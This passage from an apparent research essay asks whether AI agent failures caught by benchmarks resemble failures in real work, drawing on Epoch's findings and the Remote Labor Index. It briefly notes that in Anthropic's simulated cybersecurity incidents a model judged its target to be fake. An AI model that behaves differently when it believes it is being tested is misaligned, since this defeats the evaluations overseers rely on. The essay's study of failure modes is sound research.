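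A test suite would catch none of these mistakes. The pilot experiment ran and produced results, but the model misinterpreted them. Agents did better on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, which are also the tasks benchmarks can grade automatically. Researchers who collect failures from such benchmarks will therefore see few of the errors of judgement that Epoch found. According to a commenter on Epoch's post, 45.6% of failures on the Remote Labor Index were due to work below a professional standard, and test suites rarely measure that either.

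Some failures may still have a common cause. An agent that doesn't accept a penalty to look around a grid and one that doesn't question its own experimental results both act without checking. But a common cause is only a hypothesis until someone finds the same mechanism behind both failures, and the two examples come from different models.

To test whether failures carry over, researchers would need to have the same agent do the same job in a simulation and in real work, then sort both sets of failures into the same categories. Anthropic's simulated repeats of its real cybersecurity incidents come close to this, but a model that decided its target was fake was correct in the simulation. Before spending months on the mechanism behind a benchmark failure, researchers could take the simpler step of reading 50 failed runs from real work and counting how many failed in the same way.
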